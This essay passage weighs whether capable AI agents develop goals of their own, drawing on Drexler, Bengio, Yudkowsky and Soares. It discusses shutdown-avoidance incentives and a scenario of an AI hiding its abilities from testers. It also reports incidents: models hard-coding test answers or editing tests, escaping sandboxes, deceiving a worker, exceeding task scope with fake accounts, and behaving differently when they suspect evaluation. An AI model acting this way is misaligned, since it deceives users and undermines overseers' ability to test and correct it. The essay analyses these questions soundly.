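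Still, the system does a bounded job. It starts when a user asks a question and stops when it delivers a report. The lead model is an agent, but Drexler had always allowed for agents that provide a service.

### Did developers follow the advice?

Drexler's reputation has risen since 2023. In Astral Codex Ten's *Links For February 2024*, Scott Alexander, who had reviewed Drexler's report on Slate Star Codex, put it among the works of AI futurism that have "aged the best". Drexler himself wrote in AI Prospects' *Framework for a Hypercapable World* that systems with many components "have become dominant" and that his framework had anticipated this.

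In *My agents are working. Are yours?* (January 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark credited Drexler with seeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of services and not as an inscrutable independent agent. Clark is right that the services came first. The same issue of his newsletter opens with his own research agents, which read thousands of papers while he was hiking and wrote reports that he thought would each have taken him about a week. Each report is a bounded service. But he also planned to add "lieutenant agents" to hand out work while he slept, and expected his agents to work "increasingly of their own free will", at which point he would be delegating the choice of tasks as well.

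In the AI Prospects essay, Drexler recommends a design modelled on the way institutions run large projects. Several AI systems propose competing plans and others criticise them. People choose a plan, specialised systems carry out its parts within set limits, and monitors look for problems. He argued that such a structure can be trustworthy even if no single component is. Claude's Research feature has many components but lacks this separation of roles. The lead model makes the plan, adopts it and judges when the work is finished, and no agent has the job of criticising the findings. The system therefore fits Drexler's description of AI services better than it fits the design he recommends.

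Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has read Drexler for over a decade, defended him in Strange Cities' *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*. He thinks people who dismiss Drexler have usually misread him, and that Drexler is showing readers what they could build, not quite predicting or recommending it. This reading fits Drexler's recent essay, which says he is not making predictions. It is harder to reconcile with Drexler's claim that events have supported his view, or with his 2019 argument that general agents offer no compelling value.

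Cotton-Barratt also listed questions that Drexler says little about. The first is when people would still want agents if they had plenty of powerful non-agentic AI. One reader responded that Drexler had ignored such questions when people asked him directly in 2019.

Others have answered that someone who simply wants to be richer would like an agent that earns money in any way it can find. A counterargument is that if a million people run the same agent, the copies will compete away the profits. Military use is a more serious case. An agent with the whole battlefield in view can decide faster than a group of services that pass information to one another, and each side fears that the other will automate a little more. One critic of this argument said that no army would accept a weapon that could modify itself after testing, but a fixed model in full control would have the same speed advantage.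 The military argument is close to Gwern's economic claim, and Drexler's point that large projects do not *require* free-running agents doesn't answer it.

### Building a non-agent on purpose

If competition favours agents, people who want a powerful AI that is not an agent will have to build it deliberately. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues proposed such a system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (February 2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict events without lasting goals of its own.

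The design combines a world model, which generates theories that could explain the data, with an inference machine, which uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system should weigh all the plausible theories instead of committing to the best one. Suppose two theories explain a drug's trial results equally well, but only one implies that the drug is safe for children. The system should put the chance that it is safe for them at about 50%. The design also treats "someone wrote that the drug is safe" and "the drug is safe" as different statements, so that the system does not simply repeat what people tend to say.

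Karnofsky expected programmers to make a tool AI by stopping ordinary software before it acted. Bengio and his colleagues think safety has to begin with training, because training an AI either to imitate people or to pursue rewards can give it goals nobody intended.

The obvious objection is that a company with agents will outcompete one that only has a system that answers questions. Part of the proposal addresses this by using the Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI estimates the probability that the action will cause serious harm, and the action goes ahead only if the estimate is below a set limit. An automatic check should take much less time than the human review in Gwern's example. But a developer in a hurry could still raise the limit or remove the guardrail. Someone could also put a scaffold around the Scientist AI, repeatedly ask it which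 action is most likely to achieve a goal, and carry out the answers.

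## Did capable agents come with goals of their own, as Yudkowsky and Soares expected?

Bengio and his colleagues want to avoid training an AI in ways that could give it goals nobody intended. Yudkowsky and Soares have long expected developers to create such goals by accident. Whether they were right is hard to discuss because calling an AI an "agent" can make three different claims. A delivery robot that crosses town alone acts without supervision. If it finds another street when the road is closed, it keeps pursuing an outcome despite obstacles. If it heads somewhere other than the customer's address, it has a goal that nobody gave it. Coding agents plainly act without supervision, so the dispute is about persistence and unwanted goals.

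### The enchanted broom

Soares (2017), who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, illustrated the problem in a talk at Google, *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*. He used the scene in the film *Fantasia* in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water. In his version, Mickey does this by writing a program that assigns a score of 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The program predicts the score for each action it considers and picks an action with a high predicted score.

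Soares saw two difficulties. Mickey left things he cares about out of the score. In Soares's fuller version, a flooded workshop costs 10 points and a death costs a million. The program also pushes its expected score as high as it can, so "full enough" never counts as a reason to stop. Even when the cauldron is almost certainly full, another pail might help in case there is a leak. Suppose that more pouring raises the chance of a full cauldron from 99.9% to 99.99% but floods the workshop:

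| Action | Chance that the cauldron is full | Expected score in Mickey's program | Expected score by what Mickey cares about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop pouring | 99.9% | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Keep pouring | 99.99% | 0.9999 | −9.0001 |

An off switch does not easily solve this. Switching off the broom may leave the cauldron empty, so a capable program would score better by preventing the shutdown. Soares considered adding a separate score for being suspended that would apply once someone pressed a button. But if one score is easier to earn than the other, the program has a reason to get the button pressed or to keep people away from it. A correction can remove that reason. If the best expected score is 0.999 for filling the cauldron and 1 for being suspended, subtracting 0.001 from the suspension score makes them equal. However, the program then has no reason to keep the button working, and it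 might approve an update that deletes the button as useless code.

Soares called the *Fantasia* scene "pretty realistic" for fiction about AI. Six years later, a commenter under *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction* thought chatbots had shown otherwise. The commenter imagined asking a robot to fill a cauldron, with a language model only slightly beyond those of the day controlling it. The robot would fill the cauldron without flooding the room, and would stop if told to. The commenter granted that more capable systems might fail in other ways, and that concerns about deception and power-seeking remained. But Soares's story was about the difficulty of giving a generally intelligent system any common-sense goal at all. If the story were right, GPT-4 should already have made many silly, over-literal mistakes, and it mostly didn't.

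Another commenter attributed the difference to the models' learning by imitating people, who understand that "fill the cauldron" means to fill it, not to make as certain as possible that it is full. A third objected that learning by imitation would not help if someone trained a powerful planner to pursue a simple goal desperately.

### Did Yudkowsky expect AI to misunderstand people?

Yudkowsky's defenders answered that the hard part had always been getting a superintelligence to pursue human values. In their view, it would know those values just as a con artist knows what the victim hopes for, so the worry had never been about what an AI understands.

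Some critics thought this rewrote history. In a 2023 exchange, one told Yudkowsky that he had "very clearly" thought AIs would not grasp human concepts until around the time they became superintelligent, and had treated this as a major part of the problem. Barnett, the critic of Drexler's report, found some support for this in Yudkowsky's 2010 praise for the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Yudkowsky had also illustrated the danger with a genie that is asked to get someone's mother away from a building and throws her out of it. A defender who had worked with Yudkowsky and Soares for ten years replied that the remark was a forecast that superintelligence would follow soon after language understanding, not a claim that language understanding would make AI safe.

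Barnett made the narrower claim that the institute had treated *specifying* human values, or stating them in a form a machine can use, as both difficult and important. Soares's 2017 talk supports him, since the first difficulty Soares mentioned was the terms missing from Mickey's score. A model that knows people dislike floods can supply many of those terms. But this knowledge doesn't remove the danger of pushing a score as high as possible, or guarantee that the model will act on what it knows.

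In a reply that appears to be his own, Yudkowsky called the arrival of language models a small reason for optimism, because people might get AIs to think in readable sentences. He thought the success of deep learning was a larger reason for pessimism, because deep learning systems are opaque. He also argued that a safe AI needs goals such as accepting correction and having little impact on the world, which ordinary people don't have and so don't express in the text that models learn from. A critic answered that people write about those ideas too. Such writing would help with describing the goals, but developers would still have to make the system pursue them.

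### Soares's argument from long tasks

Later in 2023, Soares made a case that didn't depend on machines being literal-minded. People had been asking when those who expected agents would admit that language models did not seem to want anything. He replied that the models' lack of wants and their failure at long tasks were more or less the same fact. His argument went as follows:

1. A long-horizon task, such as a large engineering project, has many dependent steps, and surprises will upset the original plan.
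2. A system that wanders off after each surprise will rarely finish. To succeed, it has to get past the obstacle and return to the same target.
3. Soares calls this "wanting" in the behaviourist sense, whatever goes on inside the system. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples. But if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in, people might begin to.
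4. AIs will therefore show more wanting as they get better at long tasks.
5. What they want need not be what their developers trained them for. Evolution favoured humans who left many descendants, but it did so by giving them desires for things like good meals and admiring friends. Humans later invented birth control.
6. If people try to shut down a capable system that has the wrong target, they become one more obstacle for it to remove.

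As Soares said, the link between long tasks and wanting is "almost tautological". He admitted to offering less argument for the claim that the wanting is likely to have the wrong target, although the danger depends on that claim. The argument also has a gap before its last step, because persistence during a task does not imply a goal that outlasts the task or a refusal to abandon it. A plumber, for example, keeps working on a blocked pipe through setbacks, then goes home when the water runs or the customer says to stop.

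A similar dispute concerned a puzzle in which a model must work out a password from only its hash, a scrambled string that nobody can directly reverse. A person could run a program that tries billions of guesses, or pay the password's owner $5. The writer who posed the puzzle concluded that human-level intelligence already includes some agency. A critic replied that a bare language model cannot take such steps because it has to answer immediately. Its training also does not reward it for steering a text towards something easier to predict, because it is scored on predicting each word of the text as given.

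The critic was right about pretraining, but developers have since added reinforcement learning that rewards whole series of actions. Another commenter had anticipated that this would matter. The commenter thought that most pretrained models were close to being tools, because they had no preferences about the outside world that held regardless of the prompt, but that systems trained by reinforcement learning on rare, distant rewards were not.

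### A forecast that nobody could settle

One reader, apparently the AI researcher Alex Turner, asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and offered some. The reader gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI could write novels that won at least half their comparisons with random novels from a typical American bookstore, as judged by people who did not know which was which or by language models that agreed with such people at least 70% of the time. He was 85% confident that, if this happened, an AI "basically as tool-like as GPT-4" could do it, which implies about a 60% chance of both. He expected most real-world agency to come from scaffolds that prompted a model to plan, act and review its work, and not from the model itself.

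The deadline passed a year ago, and apparently nobody has run the comparison on the forecaster's terms. His 85% forecast had no test attached, because he did not know how to define "tool-like" in a way that Soares would accept. One commenter replied that this definition was almost the whole disagreement, and doubted that asking for one would help. The commenter compared the difference between tools and agents to the difference between living and non-living matter, which people could not state precisely until science had advanced. The forecaster answered that people could judge a bet without a formal definition, for example by polling AI researchers on how strongly a system seemed to want things. He also asked on what basis Soares said that GPT-4 *didn't* want things, arguing that if Soares could recognise the absence of wanting, he should be able to say what its presence would look like.

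Novels were also a weak test of Soares's argument, because the world interferes little with someone writing one, though he had used a long book series as an example himself. Coding agents are a better test, since programs fail in unexpected ways and METR found that agents can complete tasks that take people days. When a test fails, these agents look for the cause, try something else and return to the original task. This is wanting in the behaviourist sense, and it appeared along with success at long tasks, as Soares said it would. But the forecaster had denied that such success requires "general, cross-situational goal-directedness", meaning goals that a system carries from one situation to another. An agent that starts when a user asks and stops when the tests pass is consistent with his view.

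### Yudkowsky's scenario from 2017

Yudkowsky had described a route to unwanted goals in a Facebook comment in 2017. In his scenario, a company tries to train a research AI to obey orders safely. Its developers can't read the preferences that the AI's neural networks have learned. They see many false alarms and some real attempts at misbehaviour, and fix each one, but they miss strategies that arise in less visible parts of the system. Eventually the AI seems to settle into good behaviour, because it has learned what its supervisors reward and what they don't want to hear. The company keeps scaling it up while foreign governments steal the code. By then the AI contains "a little agent inside plotting", which hides its growing abilities and finally remakes the universe to suit a goal that nobody chose.

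This is the scenario that the commenter who was apparently Kokotajlo called prophetic, meaning in comparison with Drexler's report. Barnett objected to it point by point, and the commenter replied:

| Part of the scenario | Barnett's objection | The commenter's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can read the AI's preferences | People already knew in 2017 that neural networks were opaque, though Drexler probably overstated how transparent his services would be | No separate reply |
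| The AI improves itself | AIs will help human researchers, who will gradually become unnecessary | Everyone agrees about that stage, and self-improvement by the AI alone will follow it |
| It creates a sub-agent during training | This doesn't fit how developers train models | An AI that was improving itself and taking over would surely change its own network |
| An agent inside it plots | No real training run has provided significant evidence of this | Companies are trying to build agents, so future systems will contain them |
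| It conceals abilities in training | Training favours models that do impressive things, so concealment is unlikely | Barnett may be right, and it could go either way |

The commenter also thought Yudkowsky was right to set the story inside one company, because the most advanced AI was likely to come from a few large labs.

The evidence so far favours Barnett on sub-agents and self-improvement. A developer's scaffold starts the sub-agents in Claude's Research feature, and AI has sped up AI research mainly by doing researchers' work. The reply about plotting doesn't address the original claim, because an agent that a company builds openly is different from one that forms unnoticed during training. The most useful part of the scenario, which neither of them discussed much, is that developers may correct only the misbehaviour they can see. A model that then behaves well may have learned good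 conduct or just learned to recognise when people are watching. Telling which it has learned has since become a practical problem for anyone testing these systems.

### Cheating, overreach and suspicion

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It* gives an early example of a model pursuing something other than what its users wanted. Anthropic reported in its safety documentation that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a 2025 model, occasionally cheated to pass tests of its code. For example, if a test checked that a program converted 20 degrees Celsius to 68 degrees Fahrenheit, the model might make the program return 68 instead of writing the conversion. At other times it changed the test. Some users reported that it hid these shortcuts in different files, which Yudkowsky and Soares take as a sign that it knew the user wanted something else.

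They argue that nobody asked models to cheat, but that training produces models that do because it rewards any cheating that goes unnoticed. This fits what Soares had predicted. Users wanted working software, and the model aimed to pass the tests, which working software usually does. But it also fits a more ordinary explanation, that the tests were badly designed and developers can improve them. Even a lasting habit of cheating on tests would be a much more limited fault than a goal that the model pursues everywhere.

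Two of the supplement's other examples concern the models' methods more than their goals. OpenAI's o1 escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. GPT-4 told a worker it had a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a puzzle designed to keep out robots. In both cases the model was apparently trying to complete the task people had given it.

The same is true of a more serious incident in 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, a standard exercise in cybersecurity. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, and that its actions affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes one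 case in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code.

Mythos 5 behaved much more like Mickey's broom than GPT-4 had. The institute had chosen the goal, and the model pursued it in ways that ignored what its developers and the institute cared about. The common sense shown in conversation had not carried over reliably to a hard task with real obstacles. But the conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access, and the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its generally released models were off.

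Four other incidents are weaker evidence. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes Claude models gaining unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. A model that believed its instructions would have thought its targets were imaginary. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed one of the four incidents. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case as serious. This suggests such incidents are rare, though the search would have missed a model pursuing an unwanted goal without internet access.

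Other companies' agents have caused trouble too. *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026) discussed an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, along with patterns across the industry. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) plots incidents by how deceptive the agent was and by "overreach", or how far it knowingly went beyond what the user intended. Both measure conduct. An agent could score high on both while pursuing exactly the result its user asked for, so the chart can't show whether agents have goals of their own.

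Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reported that in controlled tests, Mythos 5.2, released in November, was less likely than earlier models to leave a sandbox, a closed-off environment for running software. The result matters beyond security specialists because the same underlying model powers Fable 5.2, which is available to everyone (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

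The improvement took only months, which will encourage anyone who thinks developers can train bad behaviour out of a model. Someone who finds Yudkowsky's 2017 scenario plausible will ask whether the model's aims have changed or it has become better at recognising tests. Suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of other recent Claude models. Anthropic and the UK institute have disagreed about newer models' improvement since Mythos 5, and XenoSpectrum describes the dispute as being over whether the cause is better training or awareness of being evaluated.

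Suppose, for example, that a model misbehaves in 20% of situations it believes are real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 10% of tests, testers will see it misbehave 18% of the time. If it suspects 90% of them, they will see it misbehave 2% of the time, although its behaviour outside tests is the same. Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. To correct for suspicion, testers would have to know how it affects the model's behaviour.

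### How much assurance is there?

In August 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of the dangers of its own models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) noted that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment (models acting on unwanted goals) in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe misalignment that is both widespread and unknown. It also lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

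METR reviewed this part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the assessment "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the assessment. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but METR said that Anthropic made no redactions and that the review's conclusions did not change.

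Yudkowsky and Soares can reasonably take this as support for their view that the real test comes with more capable systems. If models are safe mainly because their abilities are limited, there is less reason for reassurance as those abilities grow. But failing to rule out hidden goals is not evidence that a model has them. Their theory would also be hard to test if good behaviour always counted as concealment.

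Soares was right that agents would become more persistent as they got better at long tasks, and he and Yudkowsky were both right that training would produce behaviour nobody had asked for. Their early examples made AI look far more literal-minded than chatbots proved to be, although the broom example seems less dated after Mythos 5's conduct. Their central prediction was that capable agents would pursue outcomes of their own, and so far the only evidence for it is that models have cheated on tests. None of these incidents shows a model carrying an unwanted goal from one task to the next, so Drexler may still be right that such drives are not inherent in intelligence.
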